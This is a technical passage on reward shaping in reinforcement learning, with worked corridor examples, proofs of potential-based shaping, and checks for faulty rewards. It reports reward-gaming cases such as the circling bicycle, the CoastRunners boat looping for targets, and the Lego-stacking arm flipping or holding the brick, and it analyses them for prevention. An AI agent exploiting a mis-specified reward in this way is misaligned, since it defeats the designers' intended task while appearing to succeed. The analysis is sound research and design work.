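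*Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries that an agent writes when its history gets too long. The agent cites the turns it considers critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, then gives those turns more weight. The method outperformed the strongest existing methods on difficult search and research tasks.

These methods improve credit assignment, but they work only if some attempts succeed. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) addresses that problem by starting agents near the end of a task and then moving the starting point earlier, as designers do with robots.

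Some tasks may still be out of reach for a given model. Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects and eventually stabilized the training, but the model did not learn. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and a stronger model provides feedback on every token. The Qwen developers reported reaching a leading maths score this way with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. Such dense feedback is available only if a stronger model already exists.

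## How added reward changes the optimal policy, and how to check

Added reward changes the optimal policy when collecting it gives the agent a higher return than finishing the task. In the six-cell corridor, a small bonus is enough. Suppose every move to the right gives a bonus b, and a move to the left gives nothing. Entering cell 5 still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

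An agent in cell 4 can finish at once and receive 1 + b. It can also step left into cell 3, step right into cell 4 again, and repeat this forever, collecting b on every second move:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Stepping back and forth gives a higher return than finishing when 4.74b exceeds 1 + b, or when b is above about 0.27. At b = 0.3, finishing gives a return of 1.30 and stepping back and forth gives 1.42. The optimal agent therefore walks straight to cell 4 but never enters cell 5, so anyone who watched only its first four moves would think it had learned the task.

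The largest safe bonus depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Bonus above which the agent should never finish |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | None, finishing is always better |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0, any bonus is too large |

A bonus of 0.1 is therefore harmless at γ = 0.9 but ruins the task at γ = 0.99. Designers often raise γ to give a distant goal more weight, and this can break a working reward even if the reward itself stays the same.

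### Bonuses the agent can collect again

The corridor bonus does harm because the agent can undo its progress without penalty and then earn the same bonus again. The best-known real case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles.

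The bicycle can earn more reward by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose it earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away, with no discounting or reward for arriving. A straight ride earns 1,000 points. One lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres further away, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, the bicycle has earned more than it would from a straight ride, and it can keep earning points.

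The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give a different account of the bicycle example, in which the added reward was for balancing and turning towards the goal risked a fall. The agent would gain from circling under that reward too. In Parr's other example, a robot soccer player given an added reward for getting the ball "vibrates" against it, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

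OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same fault in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

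OpenAI's researchers trained on the game's own score, without adding a shaping reward, because they assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The targets still worked like a shaping reward, since they gave the player points for intermediate steps along the course. If the targets had not reappeared, the player could have collected the lagoon's points only once.

### Staying too long and leaving too early

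Designers also reward agents for being in a good state, such as close to the goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor can stand still, and each step that ends in cell 4 gives a reward of c. Waiting there forever gives a discounted return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, which is more than the 1 for finishing if c is above 0.1. The agent can exploit this reward without going in a circle, as long as it avoids ending the episode, because the reward stops there.

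Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe a version of this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, and rewarded it for holding the brick off the table. While they were designing the reward, one agent kept holding the brick because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

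Penalties have the opposite effect. In the corridor with a trapdoor, a reward of −1 per step made it optimal to leave at once by the wrong exit. The same can happen even when failure carries a large penalty, if the task is long. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second of its trip and 50 points for a crash that ends the trip. Without discounting, crashing immediately gives a higher return than driving on whenever more than 50 seconds remain.

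Even adding the same amount to every step can cause either problem. A positive amount rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative amount rewards it for ending it early. The change is harmless only when the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the episode's length, for example when every episode has the same length or the task never ends.

### Stopping at a subgoal

A one-time bonus is usually safer because, after the agent collects it, it no longer affects which action is best. It can still change the optimal policy if collecting it makes the goal harder or impossible to reach. Suppose a one-way door in cell 2 leads to a closed room that gives a bonus of 0.9 on entry. The goal is worth only 0.81 from cell 2, so the optimal policy is to go through the door.

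Popov's team saw related failures in the Lego task. Their rewards for reaching and grasping led one agent to pick up the brick in a way that made stacking it impractical. Another agent flipped the brick over instead of grasping it. Grasping was a sensible subgoal, but the program tested for it by measuring the height of the wrong point on the brick, and flipping the brick raised that point enough to earn the reward.

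### A faulty reward or a stuck learner

An agent can also stop at a subgoal even though finishing the task would earn a higher return. In that case the reward still makes the right behaviour optimal, but the learning algorithm has failed to find it. This can look identical to a failure in which the added reward makes stopping optimal.

In one version of the Lego experiments, for example, the arm received 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once it had stacked the bricks. Episodes lasted 150 steps. An agent that lifts the brick with 100 steps left can hold it until the end for 25 points. If it instead spends 20 of those steps stacking the brick and earns nothing during them, it still collects 80 points from the remaining 80. Stacking therefore earns more, yet learning never progressed beyond grasping.

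Popov and colleagues got past this point in two ways. They added reward terms that varied smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the held brick closer to the other. They also tried starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. With those starts, some agents learned stacking from an even simpler reward, given only for grasping and stacking. Changing the starting position doesn't change which action is best in a given state, so stacking must already have had a higher return than holding.

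Changing the starting positions could replace the shaping. When each episode started at some point in a successful attempt by an earlier controller, every agent learned the whole task within a million steps using only the stacking reward.

The designer can tell the two failures apart by using the training reward to score a behaviour known to be good. If it scores higher than what the agent learned, the learner is stuck, and if it scores lower, the problem is the reward. The boat agent's loop scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so a better algorithm would have made no difference. The guided agents on the hard Reacher task were stuck, because the minimum-time policies scored higher than they did even on the guiding reward.

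*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) includes enough numbers to apply this test to the small grid with food and water. The metric is again the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. One of the paper's rewards gave the agent 1 for each step when it was not hungry, 0.2 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty.

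The best policy by the metric is fed for about 96 of the 200 steps. Even if it were thirsty on all the others, it would earn 96 − 104 × 0.05 ≈ 91 before discounting. An agent that drinks but never eats earns at most 200 × 0.2 = 40. But the agents trained on this reward, using three algorithms with a range of settings, were fed for only 1.6 steps on average. Most had probably learned to stay by the water. The small reward for not being thirsty left eating as the better choice, but it let agents settle for drinking alone.

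A stuck learner and a faulty reward need different remedies. More exploration, easier starting states or longer training may help a stuck learner, but if the reward is faulty, they all help the agent find the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Four checks

Designers can find most of these faults with simple tests. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and used them to find near-universal flaws in published rewards for self-driving cars. The four checks below are ordered from least to most effort, and the first three need no training.

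The quickest check is to add up the shaping reward around every cycle, meaning any series of actions that returns the agent to its starting state. In the corridor, a step right and a step left together earn b. A lap on the bicycle earns 60 points. Standing still counts as a cycle of one step, so this check also catches a reward for each step of holding a brick. Parr gives the rule that, in tasks without discounting, every cycle should add up to zero. The agent has a reason to stay in a cycle with a positive total and to leave one with a negative total. Subtracting b for each move to the left would bring the corridor's cycle to zero.

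Large tasks have too many cycles to list, so it is more practical to check the actions the agent can undo, such as approaching and retreating, picking up and putting down, or opening and closing. A nonzero total doesn't prove that the optimal policy has changed. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 fails this test but leaves the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 0.9. The exact condition is slightly different with discounting, and potential-based shaping meets it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that are not potential-based.

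The cycle check misses faults that occur only once per episode, such as the one-way door. The second check is therefore to write down a good trajectory and a few deliberately bad ones, then calculate the return of each under the training reward, using the real discount factor. For the corridor, the results are:

| Behaviour | Task reward only, γ = 0.9 | b = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | b = 0.3, γ = 0.9 | b = 0.1, γ = 0.99 |
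|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 1.45 |
| Back and forth between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 5.03 |
| Walk to cell 4, then back and forth | 0 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 5.17 |

If a bad trajectory earns a higher return than the intended one, the reward is faulty, but if none does, the designer may have missed one. At b = 0.3, for example, a designer who tested only moving back and forth at the start of the corridor would have accepted a faulty reward, because the fault shows up when the agent moves back and forth next to the goal. Good trajectories to test include doing nothing, failing as soon as possible, repeating the most rewarding subgoal, and stopping just before the end.

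For the third check, the designer builds a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, and solves it once with the shaping reward and once without. A standard method is value iteration, which sets every state's value to 0 and then repeatedly replaces each value with the largest expected R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the available actions, until the values stop changing. The designer then lists the states where the best action differs between the two solutions. In the corridor with b = 0.3, the only such state is cell 4.

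Because value iteration finds the true optimum, any difference comes from the reward and not from a learner that got stuck. The small version has to keep the features an agent might exploit, including the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and any actions the agent can undo. Solving it at several sizes also helps, since the goal reward of 10 in the trapdoor corridor was large enough at five moves but not at nine.

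Finally, the designer trains the agent and judges it only by the task metric. Co-Reyes and colleagues followed the same rule when they changed the training environment. In the corridor with b = 0.3, an agent that switches from finishing to going back and forth raises its training return from 1.88 to 1.96, which would look like an improvement on a graph, while its task return falls from 0.66 to 0.

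It still helps to record both the training return and the metric. If the return keeps rising while the metric stays flat or falls, the reward is the likely cause. If both are flat, the agent is probably not learning. Training is a poor substitute for the first three checks, though. Muslimani and colleagues point out that training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. They add that designers who adjust a reward until the trained agent behaves well may be fitting it to one algorithm or one setting.

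### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani's team proposes a measure that extends the second check from one comparison to many. A person ranks a set of behaviours from best to worst. The reward function and discount factor also produce a ranking, by expected return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

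P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In their example, a car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth behaviour, driving in a way that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

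| Behaviour | Expected return | Rank by the reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive with a 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The disagreement is serious because, under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the crash risk is below one in six.

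Doubling the crash penalty to 100 lowers the expected return of the risky driving to −1, which is worse than staying parked, and raises the coefficient to 1. But driving with a 9% risk of crashing would still have a higher expected return than staying parked. A coefficient of 1 applies only to the behaviours on the list, so the list should include ways of exploiting the reward as well as ordinary good and bad attempts.

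The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. With 12 behaviours there are 66 pairs, and a reward that swaps only the best two scores 64/66, or 0.97, despite making the wrong behaviour optimal. The equal weighting is partly deliberate, because Muslimani and colleagues wanted to measure how well a reward ranks all behaviours, including those the agent goes through while learning. A designer who cares mainly about the final policy should check which pairs the reward misorders, especially among the best behaviours.

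The researchers used sets of 12 trajectories in practice. For 54 reward functions on the food-and-water grid, they compared the coefficients from small sets with those from a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12 and 0.93 for sets of 25. The coefficients varied a good deal between small sets, so a designer choosing between two similar rewards would need more than 12 trajectories.

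They then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven practitioners, all of whom had done research in reinforcement learning, took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. Each of them learned the rules of the food-and-water grid and studied a ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips. They believed that the ranking came from a domain expert, although the researchers had generated it from the task metric. They then saw pairs of reward functions and had to choose the one that better matched the expert's preferences. Every participant worked under three conditions:

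| Information given | Choices of the better reward | Mental workload, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot comparing the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

A reward counted as better if agents trained on it scored higher on the metric, averaged over three algorithms and many settings. The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant, and the comparison excludes the time needed to produce the ranking.

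Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though the two rewards in most pairs led to very different results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, while those trained on the better one were fed for about 30 to 52. The worse reward in each of these pairs gave a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one never did. Three participants chose correctly every time without the coefficient, so it is possible to spot the fault by reading the numbers.

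The evidence for the coefficient is more limited. The ranking came from the same metric used to judge which reward was better, so it contained none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a real expert. Participants could also do well by picking whichever reward had the higher coefficient, without understanding why, and none were asked to write a reward from scratch. The study shows that the coefficient is useful when someone has already ranked the right behaviours and the two rewards differ greatly.

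## Potential-based shaping: adding reward without changing the optimum

Parr's rule for tasks without discounting is that the shaping reward should add up to zero around every cycle. One form of shaping meets this rule automatically, along with the version of it that discounting requires. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state and is usually an estimate of how close the state is to success. On every step, the agent then receives the discounted change in potential:

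F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor that the agent applies to the task reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any bounded Φ, even one that guides the agent badly.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

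The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This continues down the line (mathematicians call it a telescoping sum), so after N steps only two terms remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and γ < 1, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, leaving a shaping return of −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Tasks that end also need a condition on the potential of the final state.

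The terms cancel in every individual run, so they also cancel on average when outcomes are random. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum with shaping also falls 0.01 short without it, which matters because real agents rarely reach the exact optimum.

In terms of values, shaping subtracts the same number from every action in a state:

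Q\*_shaped(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues reached this result by a different route. They started from the equation that defines Q\* and subtracted Φ(s) from both sides:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the equation that defines optimal values, with R + F as the reward and Q\* − Φ as the values, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal values of the shaped task. Without discounting, their proof also requires every policy to end the episode eventually.

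### The corridor with a potential

In the six-cell corridor, a natural potential is Φ(s) = −0.1 × (distance to the goal). With γ = 0.9, it gives these shaping rewards:

| Cell | Φ | F for moving right | F for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 (hits the wall) |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

Moving right gives a higher immediate reward than moving left in every cell. On the direct route, the five bonuses have a discounted sum of 0.14 + 0.117 + 0.097 + 0.080 + 0.066 = 0.5, which is −Φ(0). An agent that circles for ever between cells 0 and 1 receives 0.14, −0.05, 0.14, −0.05 and so on. That also comes to

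(0.14 − 0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.5.

| Behaviour from cell 0 | Task return | Shaping return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal | 0.656 | 0.5 | 1.156 |
| Back and forth between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walk to cell 4, then back and forth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Push against the wall for ever | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A flat bonus of 0.3 for each move to the right gave the third behaviour a higher return than the direct route. With potential-based shaping, the return for reaching the goal is always 0.656 higher than the return for failing to reach it.

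Circling between cells 0 and 1 gains the agent nothing overall, even though each lap brings in a positive shaping reward of 0.095. An agent in cell 0 always has a shaping return of 0.5 ahead of it, and a lap delays that return by two steps, which reduces its value to 0.405. The lap therefore loses as much as it gains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Bahrpeyma (August 2026), points out that people sometimes overstate the theorem, as if a cycle could never produce any shaping reward. A cycle can produce shaping reward, but the theorem rules out a higher total return from going round.

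### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and task reward, though not necessarily for all. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but a designer who knows it well may have many other safe choices.

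A flat bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right is not potential-based. At γ = 0.9, it doesn't change the optimal policy in the corridor when the goal is worth 1. If the goal is worth only 0.3, an agent in cell 4 gets a discounted return of 0.4 for finishing and 0.47 for going back and forth forever, so the optimal policy is never to finish. The potential-based bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged for any goal reward.

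*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies when the task is known. Other researchers have looked for ways to add particular kinds of bonus without changing the optimum. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that takes back each novelty bonus before the episode ends. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 at the start, the method has to subtract 1/0.9⁵ ≈ 1.69 five steps later for the discounted amounts to cancel. The agent still gets the bonus soon after it explores, but its return for the episode is unchanged.

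Forbes and colleagues tested that method in small grid worlds. A later version uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus when the bonus would change which action is best. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards, this version kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while the earlier corrections had done no better than using no bonus. Its guarantee depends on training settling on a stable policy.

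### Why the potential must be zero where the task ends

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. It depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the optimal policy and that setting Φ to zero at the end of every episode prevents the change.

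In Grześ's example, the agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The fault can also appear with a single goal, because the agent may be able to avoid finishing. Suppose every cell of the corridor, including the goal, has a potential of −2. Then F = 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 on every step, which is a constant bonus for staying in the episode. From cell 4, finishing gives 1.2 and wandering forever gives 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the goal's potential is 0 instead, the last step gives a shaping reward of 2, so finishing is worth 3. Wandering is still worth 2, and the gap is again the task reward of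 1.

The potential of the final state has to be zero, but the shaping reward for entering that state usually isn't zero, so the last step still needs its shaping reward. In earlier work, Grześ recommended omitting this reward, but later found that doing so does not solve the problem. In the example just given, omitting it would make finishing worth 1 and wandering worth 2.

This rule can produce rewards that look like mistakes. If Φ is half the cell number, it rises from 0 in cell 0 to 2 in cell 4, then drops to 0 at the goal. The agent collects a bonus for each of its first four moves, then receives a shaping reward of −2 for reaching the goal, which outweighs the task reward of 1. Finishing from cell 4 is still optimal because its return is −1, compared with −2 for never finishing.

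The rule applies to failures as well as successes. With the distance-based potential, an agent that takes a trapdoor from cell 0 moves from a potential of −0.5 to 0, so it receives a bonus of 0.5 for failing. It would have collected the same shaping return by doing anything else. A designer who tries to remove this bonus by giving the trapdoor a low potential breaks the guarantee, although in this corridor the change would happen to favour the right policy.

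### Potentials and starting values

Potential-based shaping is closely related to a much simpler technique, choosing the initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with every estimate at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its estimates for each state start at Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every update.

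The corridor shows how this works. Suppose each agent moves from cell 0 to cell 1 for the first time and replaces its old estimate completely:

| | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shaping, starting at 0 | 0 | 0.14 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| No shaping, starting at Φ | −0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions would behave identically with shaping and with the changed starting values. This includes an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, one that takes that action but sometimes acts at random instead, and one that chooses each action with a probability based on the differences between estimates.

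The result also explains why Koenig could make a goal reward work like a step cost by starting every estimate at 1. This is equivalent to using a potential of 1 everywhere except the goal. The shaped reward is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on each step that does not reach the goal and 1 − 1 = 0 on the step that does.

For a small task with a table of values, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values and leaving the reward alone. But the equivalence applies only to algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, such as Q-learning and its close relatives. With a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and it is hard to make a new network output Φ exactly. The equivalence also fails if the agent's choices depend on the size of an estimate and not only on how it compares with the others.

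With neural networks, even seemingly harmless changes to Φ can affect how well shaping works. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to Φ had such an effect, although in theory it only shifts every return by the same amount.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by learning it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

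F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The number added on arriving in a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it, so the sum still telescopes, this time to −Φ(s₀, t₀). Devlin and Kudenko showed that the potential need not converge, although some researchers had assumed that it had to before the agent could. They also tested agents with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

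The equivalence with starting values no longer holds, because a starting value cannot reflect later changes in Φ. The agent can also rank actions wrongly for a while. Suppose it last updated its estimate for moving right from cell 2 when Φ(2) was −0.3, and its estimate for moving left after Φ(2) had fallen to −0.6. If both estimates were accurate at the time, they are 0.81 + 0.3 = 1.11 for moving right and 0.656 + 0.6 = 1.26 for moving left. Moving left wrongly looks better until the agent tries moving right again. Devlin and Kudenko note that for a single agent such errors are temporary under the usual conditions for convergence.

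The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee depends on what determines the potential. If the potential follows a schedule set in advance, the theorem applies once the state includes the time. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates or the contents of its memory, the guarantee covers only a larger process that includes those things, and shaping may not preserve the optimal policies of the original task.

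Potentials that depend on a subgoal need similar care. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) has a language model plan a list of subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. It uses the score as a potential and concludes that even badly wrong scores cannot change the optimal policies. However, its algorithm computes both terms of F with the old subgoal, even on the step where the subgoal changes. If the score for "get the key" has reached 1 and the score for "open the door" starts at 0, the reward for getting the key is never subtracted, so it becomes an ordinary subgoal bonus, which can change the optimum. Scoring the new state with the new subgoal, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation.

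Their numerical check also gives the final state a nonzero potential. In a task with three states and γ = 0.9, the best policy returns 0.9 without shaping. With a potential of 1 everywhere except a final potential of zero, it should return 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. They report 0.71 because the final state's potential adds 0.81. The optimal policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. A potential of −3 everywhere would have changed it, since staying at the start forever would return 2 and finishing only 1.47.

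### Advice about actions

It is often easier to say which action is good than which state is good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum now telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Shaping subtracts a different number from each action's value, so the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

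Without this correction, the advice can make the agent do the opposite of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the corridor to move right, and sets Φ to 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left. In cell 0, the true values of moving right and left are 0.656 and 0.590. After shaping, they are −0.344 and 0.590, so an agent without the correction moves left. With the correction, the agent follows the advice at the start, when its estimates are all 0, and later chooses by the true values.

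### Turning an arbitrary reward into a potential

Designers often have a shaping reward in mind but no potential that would produce it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any reward R† automatically. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second set of values Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy

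Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

and rearranging this gives a shaping reward F that equals R† on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent needed no correction when choosing actions as long as Φ started at zero. On a 20 × 20 grid, they used a reward for moving right or down, towards the goal. Adding it directly trapped the agent in a cycle, while converting it first made learning faster.

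*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in the argument. The number to add back is the current Φ, and the starting value is right only for the first step. There is also reason to doubt that the original method could work, because if F equals R† on average, an agent that maximises R + F is maximising R + R†, which the conversion was supposed to avoid.

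The original tests used only helpful advice, so they didn't reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid and rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. With the original method, the agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding back the current Φ fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training, so the agent adds back a lower value than it used to shape the reward, which discourages the advised action.

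Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its task values and the advice values separately, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. The method found the optimal policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both on the large grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. On the small grid, however, the researchers tuned how quickly ξ fell for each kind of advice, and the best setting was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune it that way.

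### Replay, normalisation and time limits

The theorem compares two decision problems, one with shaping and one without. It does not cover everything a modern learning algorithm does to the reward before it reaches the network, and Bahrpeyma finds that theory and practice often diverge at this stage.

Replay is safe with a fixed potential, because a stored shaping reward never goes out of date. With a changing potential, the designer has to decide whether to recompute it. Suppose the agent moved from cell 2 to cell 3 when their potentials were −0.3 and −0.2, and the potentials have since doubled to −0.6 and −0.4:

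| Potentials used | Shaping reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 3 |
|---|---|
| Both old | 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Both new | 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Old for cell 2, new for cell 3 | 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.06 |

The mixed version penalises a move towards the goal, and Bahrpeyma warns that it invalidates the proof. Using the new Φ for both potentials is ordinary fixed shaping until Φ changes, but each revision gives the agent a slightly different problem. Keeping the old rewards matches the order in which things happened, but the memory then contains rewards from many versions of Φ. There is no proof that a neural network will learn well from either of these two consistent choices.

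Normalisation is safe if it only divides the combined reward by a fixed positive number. Many implementations divide by a running estimate instead, so until the estimate settles, the amount added on arriving in a state differs slightly from the amount subtracted on leaving it. Subtracting the average reward is worse, because it shifts every step's reward by a constant and so changes how much the agent gains from a longer episode. Clipping can also break the guarantee. In the corridor with a potential of −2 in every cell but the goal, the last step gives a combined reward of 3. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes finishing from cell 4 worth only 1, while wandering is still worth 2.

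If the task ends when time runs out, the final state's potential must be zero, even though the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier. If the timeout only interrupts training, the last state should keep its usual potential, because the algorithm still estimates the return from there. For example, suppose a timeout interrupts training when an agent in the corridor reaches cell 3, where its shaped value is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. With the usual potential of −0.2, the discounted value of stepping into cell 3 is 0.9 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 0.81, which is correct. With a potential of zero, it would be 0.99, and the agent would learn that running out of time in cell 3 is better than passing through it.

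### Implementing it correctly

1. Write Φ as a function of the state, with values that stay within fixed bounds. If it depends on a subgoal or the time, include that in the state. Shifting Φ so that it approaches zero near the goal avoids a large jump on the last step.
2. Set Φ to zero wherever the task truly ends, whether in success or failure. Keep the usual potential at a timeout if the algorithm goes on estimating the return from there.
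3. Calculate F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the agent's own γ, and have the program read γ from the same setting so that the two cannot drift apart. Parr notes that people sometimes leave γ out. With Φ equal to half the cell number and zero at the goal, doing so makes finishing from cell 4 worth −1 and going back and forth worth −0.26, so the agent should never finish.
4. Apply any clipping to the task reward before adding F, and don't subtract an average from the sum.
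5. If Φ changes during training, save its value when the agent arrives in a state and subtract that same value when it leaves. When recomputing stored rewards, use one version of Φ for both terms.
6. If Φ depends on the action, add it back when choosing actions.
7. Run some random episodes and record the rewards exactly as the learning algorithm receives them. Subtract the task rewards and add up what remains, with discounting. The total should be −Φ(s₀) for an episode that ended and γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) for one that timed out after N steps and kept its usual potential. In the corridor, every finished episode from cell 0 should give 0.5, whatever route the agent took.

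## When shaping speeds learning and when it slows it

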